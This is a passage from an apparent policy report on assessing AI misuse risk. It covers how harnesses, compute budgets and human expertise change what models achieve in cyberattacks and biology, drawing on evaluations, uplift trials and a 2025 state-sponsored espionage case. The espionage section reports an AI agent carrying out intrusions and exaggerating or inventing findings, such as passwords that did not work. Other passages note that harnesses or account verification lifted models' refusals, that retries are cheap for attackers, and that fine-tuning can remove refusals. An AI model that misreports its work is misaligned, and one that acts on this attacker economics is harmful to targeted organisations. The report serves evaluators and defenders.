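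These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models that had little training in using tools. Developers now train models to work as agents, which makes it hard to tell how the same model would perform without the enhancement. The "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues suggested has lasted better as a policy idea. Protective measures would start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for tools that people will add later. The safety margin in the EU Code has the same purpose.

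### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison for cyber misuse. They tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and scored each vulnerability found by its severity and technical difficulty. They also ran one of the agents, ARTEMIS, on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Harness | Model | Score on the live network | Capture-the-flag tasks solved |
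|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixture of models | 95.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | – |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

With GPT-5, the score on the live network ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the harness. Switching models inside CyAgent changed the score by only about 4 points, but replacing GPT-5 in ARTEMIS with a mixture of other models raised it by 42 points. An evaluator who had used only CyAgent would have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one trial, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

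Part of the gap comes from how long the agents kept working. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked through the ten hours that counted. Every finding adds to the score, so stopping early lowers it.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS scored less than 3 points higher than CyAgent with the same model, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and stay on track but adds no security knowledge, and that this help matters much less in a short exercise on a single machine. An evaluator who relies on capture-the-flag tasks could therefore miss most of what a harness adds to a real intrusion.

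The harness also affected whether the models refused. Two other harnesses found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models carried it out in ARTEMIS. Counting those refusals as a lack of ability would have been a serious mistake.

The evidence from outside cybersecurity is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a controlled comparison with differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and a larger study in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models.

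*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, found that the choice of harness had little effect on success. It tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses only 0.3%. The models were all recent and fairly capable, and so were the harnesses, so neither was likely to explain much of the variation. The harness did affect token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so someone with a fixed token budget could solve about twice as many tasks with the first.

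*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) helps explain the conflicting results. It measures how closely different harnesses agree when they rank the same models, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing a model in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. That's good advice for comparing models, but for a misuse assessment, the average across harnesses matters less than the best result a threat actor could realistically get, because the actor can pick the best harness.

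### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber services, made some of the strongest claims yet about attack harnesses in *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026). The report introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by how well they can carry out cyberattacks without human help. Each of 18 American and Chinese models controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no tool menu or additional scaffolding.

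The index averages two scores. One measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. The other measures how far it gets through an intrusion into a test network, from first contact to full administrative control, with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen scored the intrusions from network and security logs, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success.

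Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. But Booz Allen also reported that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when paired with an attack harness, and concluded that a harness can matter at least as much as the model.

This would be a very large effect, but Booz Allen gave no score for Sonnet with the harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the harness as closing a 67-point gap, which is the difference between the two models' scores without a harness. The real improvement may have been much narrower. Booz Allen writes that most models stalled just short of taking over the network, and that fairly simple software closed this remaining gap for less capable models. Sonnet 5 had also scored zero at finding software flaws, and a harness that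 helps with an intrusion won't necessarily fix that.

Booz Allen also gave no result for Mythos in the same attack harness, so its results don't show whether the harness makes the two models equal or improves both and leaves Mythos ahead. The firm didn't test open-weight or Chinese models with optimised harnesses either, though it thinks its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations already exist. Those tests would be especially useful because anyone can assemble such a combination and no developer can shut it down.

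Booz Allen soon published an updated edition with an addendum that replaced parts of the ranking but left the original text unchanged. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the new results, in which GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in reliably taking over the network. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models. Claude Opus 5 was first, and three models had reached what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, was seventh. Booz Allen still tests every model without additional scaffolding, even though it argues that the full system is what matters.

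Sanabria, who writes about security for defenders, complains that the index omits what each attack cost. He also assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks, although Booz Allen describes the network as defended. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results because it launched the index with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attacks. The rankings without a harness have a published method and scores, so they deserve more weight than the single sentence about Sonnet.

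### Does the system matter more than the model?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and publicised several serious software flaws that the model had found. Within days, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around a model, including the expertise built into it. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a security firm that sells such a system.

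Fort divided the work into stages: searching a large body of code, recognising a flaw, ruling out false alarms, writing a fix and, for an attacker, turning the flaw into a working attack. He then tested whether recognising a flaw required Mythos. AISLE extracted the relevant parts of some of the code that Anthropic had publicised and gave them to small or cheap models in a single request, without tools.

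All eight models, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the best-known flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one model fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The models also raised many false alarms. When AISLE gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised it as safe every time. Fort took this as further evidence that a model needs a system around it to check its results.

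Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by finding the relevant code among FreeBSD's millions of lines and handing it to the models. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another security company, tested this objection. None of the models it tested found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given only the function that contained it. They found it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked.

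*AgentCyberRange* (2026) supports the same objection with a different kind of task. GPT-5.5 broke into 19% of test websites on the first attempt when it had to find the weak point itself, and 36% when the testers told it which web addresses were vulnerable. Fort had also acknowledged the problem, calling his results an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search, but he argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them.

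Fort's *System Over Model* shows this with a simple scanner that examines every file in a program. A cheap model first writes notes on what each file's code does, then looks for flaws using prompts written for common memory errors, and checks its findings in several rounds. When given the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, most of the six models found the flaw in at least two of three runs and did not report it in the corrected version.

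AISLE then ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scanner flagged hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The model costs for this and all the other experiments totaled less than $100.

The reply answers much of the objection. Cheap models can find some real flaws without being pointed to the right function, and Fort's results differ from Semgrep's even though both gave models the whole file. If the notes, prompts and repeated checks explain the difference, that is evidence that the system matters. But they also contain security knowledge from people at AISLE, and a novice could not easily have written them.

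The scanner's results don't yet show that cheap models can replace Mythos. Detecting a known flaw in its file does not prove that the flaw would have ranked among the top 30 to 40 candidates that AISLE reviewed. The coding assistants also helped with the final review, so the small models did not work alone. Fort admits that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE's own commercial system has found.

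That commercial system has a stronger record. By AISLE's count, more than 200 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have been found with widely available models or models derived from open-source ones. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) says the system combines proprietary models with open-source models that AISLE has trained further. The record is good evidence that people can find serious flaws without Mythos. Testing whether the system matters more than the model would require running Mythos in AISLE's system and the small models in Anthropic's.

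The dispute is also mostly about defence. A defender can stop once a flaw is found and fixed, but an attacker has to exploit it, which AISLE did not test. Fort's evidence is therefore more useful for judging who can find a flaw than who can exploit one. He accepts that Mythos stands out at constructing sophisticated attacks, although he expects tools to narrow the gap.

### The November 2025 espionage case

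Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who built their own harness. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

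The attackers' framework divided each operation into tasks for several copies of Claude. It tracked progress, moved the operation from one phase to the next and combined the results. It also saved information between sessions, so Claude could resume work over several days without a person explaining everything again. ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built for authorised testing, performs the same functions.

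The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source programs that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. They spent most of their own effort connecting these programs to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* also reports that the attackers put their effort into the connecting software and used no exotic malware. An assessor who looked only for new malware would have missed that software, which was the asset the group built.

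Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, approved the use of stolen passwords, and made the final decisions about which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

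Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

In this case, a general-purpose model, common tools and custom connecting software were enough for some real intrusions in 2025. How much the framework added is unclear, since nobody knows how the same group would have done with Claude Code alone. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks, but this group was well resourced and professional, so its success is weak evidence about what beginners can do.

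### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Stronger models often need less scaffolding and fewer tools for a given task. In 2025, though, Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, and the models failed almost completely without a special toolkit called Incalmo. With it, they fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others. Much of this success was due to the toolkit, and its developers had designed some of it for these particular tests.

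Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks using only a command line and standard security tools, so the need for special tools had shrunk but not disappeared. In Anthropic's comparison on one network, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding any targets when it had only the standard tools. It got further with Incalmo because the toolkit identified and exploited the weaknesses automatically. Sonnet 4.5 identified them without the toolkit.

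Results from programming tests are similar. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compares harnesses on a well-known set of software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the harness. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% in the 100-line mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in a much more elaborate harness. This may be partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve.

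How much scaffolding a model needs depends on the job as well as the model. GPT-5 needed little help with capture-the-flag tasks, but it got much further on the university network with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent. Better models also make longer jobs possible, and these put more strain on memory, planning and checking. Newer models can still do badly in an unsuitable harness, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when its score halved on HAL.

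Stronger models are more dangerous with just a plain command line, because they can do on their own what once required a special toolkit. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends tests that copy the attackers' own setup, in which the model works as a coding agent and can run the programs it writes. All three work for Scale AI, which sells such tests, but their advice fits the evidence. Evaluators should test each new model both with a plain command line and in the best available harness, since a harness built for earlier models may hold back a stronger one.

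## How much does computing power change what a misuser can do?

ARTEMIS outperformed Codex on the university network partly because it worked for ten hours, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. Longer runs use more computing power, which anyone with money can buy. A misuser can use it to run a model for longer or more often, to adapt the model or its harness before an attack, or to host a large open-weight model. Most of the evidence is about running models for longer or more often, and nearly all of it comes from cyberattacks.

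### What are extra attempts worth?

Evaluators measure the value of retrying with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model breaks into a target on 2% of attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 50 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give about 87%. At $10 an attempt, each success costs an average of $500 ($10 ÷ 0.02). An attacker who spends $500 on 50 attempts still has a 36% chance of failing every time. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes 149 attempts, which cost $1,490.

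This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. In hacking that is usually easy, because the attacker can try a stolen password and see whether it works. But a novice who asks a model for 100 versions of a laboratory plan has no easy way to tell which of them, if any, would work.

Attempts on the same target are also rarely independent, since whatever defeats one attempt often defeats the next. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 50% chance against one target in 25 and no chance against the other 24. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen target would then have only about a 4% chance of at least one success. Trying 50 different targets once each would bring that chance back to about 64%.

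Cheap attempts help a criminal most when it doesn't matter who the victim is. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the related argument that AI agents make it worthwhile to attack niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual work.

Sometimes one attempt makes the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. In that case, the formula would underestimate the attacker's chances.

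Other targets don't allow many attempts. If a login page locks an account after three failures, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 6% chance overall, and more computing power won't change that.

### The Princeton study

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI. Renting the processor for that long cost less than $36. The study assumed that the attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge, so every improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts.

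The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Its tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 tasks that nobody could solve, set aside 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. They compared five ways to improve it:

- *Repeated sampling* means starting the same task again from the beginning.
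- *More rounds* let the agent issue more commands within one attempt. The benefit shrank as the limit rose, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.
- *Prompt refinement* has the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.
- *Self-training* fine-tunes the model on its own successes at the practice tasks. Just 33 successful attempts were enough to improve its results on the test tasks. Training for longer made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.
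- *Workflow refinement* has the model redesign the steps in its harness and keep the versions that do better on the practice tasks.

Self-training and workflow refinement use computing power before the attack, and the other methods use it during the attack.

To estimate pass@k for repeated sampling, Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a success is:

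pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, 36 of the 66 possible pairs of runs contain no success, so pass@2 is 30 ÷ 66, or about 45%. The agent's overall score is the average over the tasks.

The unimproved agent scored 0.58 on a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. With the $36 budget, the best method raised the score by more than 40%, to above 0.8. Prompt refinement helped most, but retrying or allowing more rounds also produced large gains. Some of the improvement comes from counting more attempts, because the baseline allowed one try at each task, while the improved score counted a success on any try. That comparison is fair for a misuse assessment, since a real attacker can also retry.

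The largest gains applied only to targets the attacker can reset. Someone who has copied a program onto their own computer can attack it, restore it and attack it again. A live company network may lock accounts or block the attacker's address after a failure, and Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker gets only one chance at such a target. The attacker then can't retry. Preparatory methods also add much less on a small budget, because the attacker must first collect practice tasks and run the agent on them many times. An attacker can sometimes get around the one-chance limit by studying the target, building a replica and practising on that.

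The model was small and the tasks were easy even for 2025, so the figures don't transfer to current systems. For example, a model that already solves 90% of a set of tasks cannot improve by 40%. But other small models also benefit from retrying. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters scored higher on three sets of hacking tasks as the number of attempts rose from one to five, with or without fine-tuning.

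The study also matters for legal responsibility. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei notes that American negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and argues that measurements like these help judge foreseeability by showing how easily someone could make a harmful modification. A developer would have trouble arguing that a $36 improvement was unforeseeable.

### How token budgets change the results

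Newer models make much better use of large token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports tests it ran with the security company Irregular, giving models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. Attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

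Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so later gains require far more tokens than early ones. If each doubling adds 4 points, for example, going from 2 million to 50 million tokens adds about 19 points, and adding another 19 requires raising the budget to 1.25 billion.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more models and other subjects. It uses results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. It also uses results from The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Three of the five models that attempted it were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score,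 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low one, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability.

The Last Ones is a test task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate…*, no model in the Institute's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

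The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. The AI Security Institute tracks each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks grew from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. The best models' horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The Institute describes 2.5 million tokens as a relatively low limit, but accepts it because it makes horizons measurable and allows comparison between models.

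More tokens don't help with every task. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual token budget for a set of software engineering tasks, and the average score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Far larger budgets produced a similarly small gain on a test of medical conversations. The Institute thinks extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. This suggests a misuser who wants written advice about biology would gain less from a large budget than a hacker would, although a medical test is only weak evidence about biological weapons.

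A misuser with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on very hard exam questions, but only from 66% to 72% on command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, a single long attempt did better until the total budget reached 5–10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

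McFadyen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with the hacking tasks. The closest substitute is the command-line tasks, where the results suggest that a pass@k score from many short runs could understate what a recent model would achieve in one long run.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026, the strongest models no longer needed repeated attempts on some much harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

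GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve runs leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all of them. Even so, retrying can add little. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the other runs cost about the same, each success cost a tenth of the $500 in the earlier example, although each attempt cost five times as much.

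Extra computing power matters most for a model that sometimes succeeds. It adds little to a model that almost always succeeds, and it may add nothing to one that lacks a necessary skill.

The Zero Energy result estimates what the models can do under favourable conditions. The Institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a real company, someone might notice the attack during those five hours and shut the attacker out, and the attacker could not reset the target. RAND recommends testing models against active defenders for this reason, among others.

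Token costs also leave out people's time. The AI Security Institute used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging version of its own research platform, and found a five-step attack chain for under £150 in tokens. That figure excludes wages for the Institute's engineering, security and cyber teams, who spent two weeks on the project.

### Does money help attackers more than defenders?

If extra computing power helped attackers and defenders equally, larger budgets might not change the overall risk much. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench. The defence tasks were 31 questions from a public exercise in which an investigator searches a company's security logs to work out how intruders got in and what they did. Each model made three attempts at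 every task, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. Kassianik and colleagues then used the records of these runs to calculate what the models would have scored if each attempt had stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit → full run | Defence score, $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
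| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that performance improves with spending on attack tasks but depends more on using tools well on defence tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. The defence exercise is old and public. Opus 4.8 earned half the points with no tools or logs, probably because some of the answers were in its training data, and a larger budget can't improve an answer that a model has already memorised. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that cheaper computing power favours attackers in general.

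Its prices are more useful. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, came within 8 points of GPT-5.5 on the attack tasks at a similar cost per solved task ($1.45 against $1.16). Those figures appear to be the cost of all three rounds of attempts divided by the average number of tasks solved in one round. If so, each successful attempt cost about a third as much, roughly 48 cents for DeepSeek and 39 cents for GPT-5.5.

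DeepSeek used its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 times for GPT-5.5. A misuser can thus make up for a weaker model by letting it take more steps, as long as the steps are cheap. This has limits, since GLM 4.7 Flash, another small open-weight model, solved only 26% of the tasks. Spending more also gains little when a model refuses, as Claude Fable 5 did in all 117 attempts at the attack tasks.

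### How large should a test budget be?

Evaluators should raise the computing budget until the results stop improving. If they can't, they should state the budget and describe the score as a minimum. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of attempts and the number of rounds until the results level off, and showing that they have. The UK AI Security Institute asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test. The Decoder reports that the Institute now tests leading models at several budgets and treats a result as informative only if a larger budget no longer extends what the model can do.

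To decide whether a score has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in the token budget would add if the trend continued. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as levelling off. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is about 10 points, so the evaluator has stopped too early.

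A flat curve can be misleading. The model may have hit a time limit, lost track of its earlier work, or repeated one command until the tokens ran out, as the agent in the Princeton study sometimes did. A better harness might make the curve rise again, so an evaluator should read some of the failed runs before deciding the model has reached its limit.

Irregular proposed another measure, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When each attempt has a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost every attempt fails. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls, then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The most economical budget for an attacker is the one with the lowest cost per success.

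A criminal who wants to make money will probably spend close to the amount that gives the lowest cost per success, then move on to another victim if the attack fails. A state that wants one particular network may keep spending long after it stops being economical. An assessment of both actors should therefore report the lowest cost per success for the criminal and the score at a very large budget for the state. It should also give the token price and the date, because an attempt that is too expensive for a criminal today may be affordable when prices fall.

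### What does it cost to host a large model?

All these prices assume that somebody else's hardware is running the model. A misuser who wants to run an open-weight model privately needs enough memory to hold its weights:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them and in practice would run on two servers with eight each. At the rental price in the Princeton study, which works out to up to $4.50 per processor per hour, both servers would cost up to $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day.

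Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter makes the model somewhat less accurate but lets it fit on one server, which rents for about $36 an hour. Someone in Zhang's lowest budget tier, with less than $1,000, could rent the server for roughly a day. Larger models need proportionally more memory, and rental prices vary between companies, so an assessor should recalculate the cost for each model.

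Most misusers would find it easier to pay by the token than to rent a server. Kassianik and colleagues paid this way for the open-weight models they used, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host the models. Paying by the token is also usually cheaper for one person, because a rented server can handle many attempts at once and is mostly idle when it handles only one. A group making thousands of attempts could keep its own server busy, so it might not save money by paying by the token.

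The main advantages of private hosting are secrecy and control. A company that sells tokens can read the requests and usually runs only the versions of a model it has chosen to offer, so a misuser who has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals may have to host it themselves. This is easy with a small model. The 32-billion-parameter model in the Princeton study takes up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card and can run without a cloud company.

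### Can cloud providers limit computing power?

A company that rents out processors knows who is paying, how many processors the customer uses and for how long. It normally can't see which model is running or why. A misuser doesn't need a job large enough to stand out. The Princeton budget was eight processor-hours, and a customer who rents two servers for a day looks like any small AI company.

Rules for cloud companies have mostly concerned computing jobs much larger than those most misusers would run. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large models with the potential for malicious cyber use. These reports could reveal someone building a powerful model from scratch, but they would miss someone who only runs a downloaded model, as almost every misuser would.

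Identity checks on all customers would cover more people and would probably deter some novices, who would have to give a real name. They would also help investigators after an attack. They would do less against a state with its own data centres or a criminal with a stolen account. A stolen account also makes the computing power free to the thief, so cost per success is no longer a good guide to whether an attack is worthwhile.

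Companies that sell access by the token can limit what a misuser's money buys, because they can read requests and block them. Companies that rent out bare servers have no comparable way to do this. Kassianik and colleagues happened to test GPT-5.6 Sol before and after their account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. Its score on the attack tasks rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, mainly because it had refused most of them before the check. Other things may have changed between the two runs, so the check may not explain the whole difference. But for the same $2.10 per attempt, they got very little from the unverified account and a capable hacking agent from the verified one.

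Computing power is much easier to assess than to limit, since its prices are public. A developer can put a dollar budget in each threat profile and convert it into a number of attempts. If each attempt costs $10, $1,000 buys 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once against a target they can reset, but a 6% chance against one that locks them out after three failures. The profile therefore also has to include which kind of target the actor is likely to face.

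## How much human expertise does misuse still require?

A budget of $1,000 buys a novice as many attempts as it buys an expert, but the expert will usually get more out of them. The size of that advantage depends on which kinds of expertise a job requires and whether a model can supply them. There are three kinds to separate:

- *Explicit knowledge* is whatever people can write down, such as facts, protocols and computer code. Language models are very good at supplying it.
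- *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy without being able to list the signs.
- *Skill in using AI* includes knowing what to ask, what to show the model and when to doubt its answer.

The most careful measurements of how much expertise misuse still requires come from biology, where several trials have given novices access to models. For cyberattacks, the evidence on unskilled people comes mainly from real cases.

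### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised uplift trial, chance decides who gets to use the model. The researchers have to make five choices:

1. *Participants.* They should resemble the people in the threat profile. A trial of undergraduates is a poor guide to what trained virologists would gain.
2. *Control group.* Random assignment means that the two groups differ in talent and motivation only by luck. The control group normally keeps the internet, since a real misuser would have it.
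3. *Task.* Researchers normally use a proxy task.
4. *Time limit.* A short limit favours the group that gets quick answers. A long one lets the control group find the same information by searching.
5. *Outcome.* Researchers should publish their measure of success in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. Whoever scores the work should not know which group it came from.

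A trial with few successes can detect only large effects. If 5 of 75 people succeed without a model and 10 of 75 succeed with one, the success rate has doubled, but luck alone would produce a gap that large fairly often. The difference would not be statistically significant, but that wouldn't show that the model had no effect.

Many studies called "uplift studies" lack some of these features. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label as a main term because the label doesn't specify a study's design or even the direction of the effect.

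In an early trial by RAND (2024), teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The trial found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The researchers wanted future studies to use more models and more people, which would make the tests more sensitive. The result is now mainly of historical interest because much better models have replaced the ones RAND tested.

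### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks. Ten participants, who had no scientific background, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task under one of the two conditions. Only this second group was randomly assigned. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with model access could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025.

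Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or 18% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the assisted novices gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers.

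The same caution applies to a result from the UK AI Security Institute. CSIS reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, the rate with a model would have been 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

The gains in Zhang and colleagues' study varied a lot between tasks. On one DNA design task, the average score rose from 17% to 78%. On a long virology task, there was no gain, with the control group scoring 58% and the assisted group 53%. The researchers had given everyone in that task the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the model's advantage. If they are right, much of a model's help to a novice is in finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some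 models refused to help, so the lack of gain may have other causes.

Assisted novices outscored unassisted experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, but they often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, for example, they scored 25% while the models alone scored 49%. Many novices apparently overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though deferring helps only when the model is usually right.

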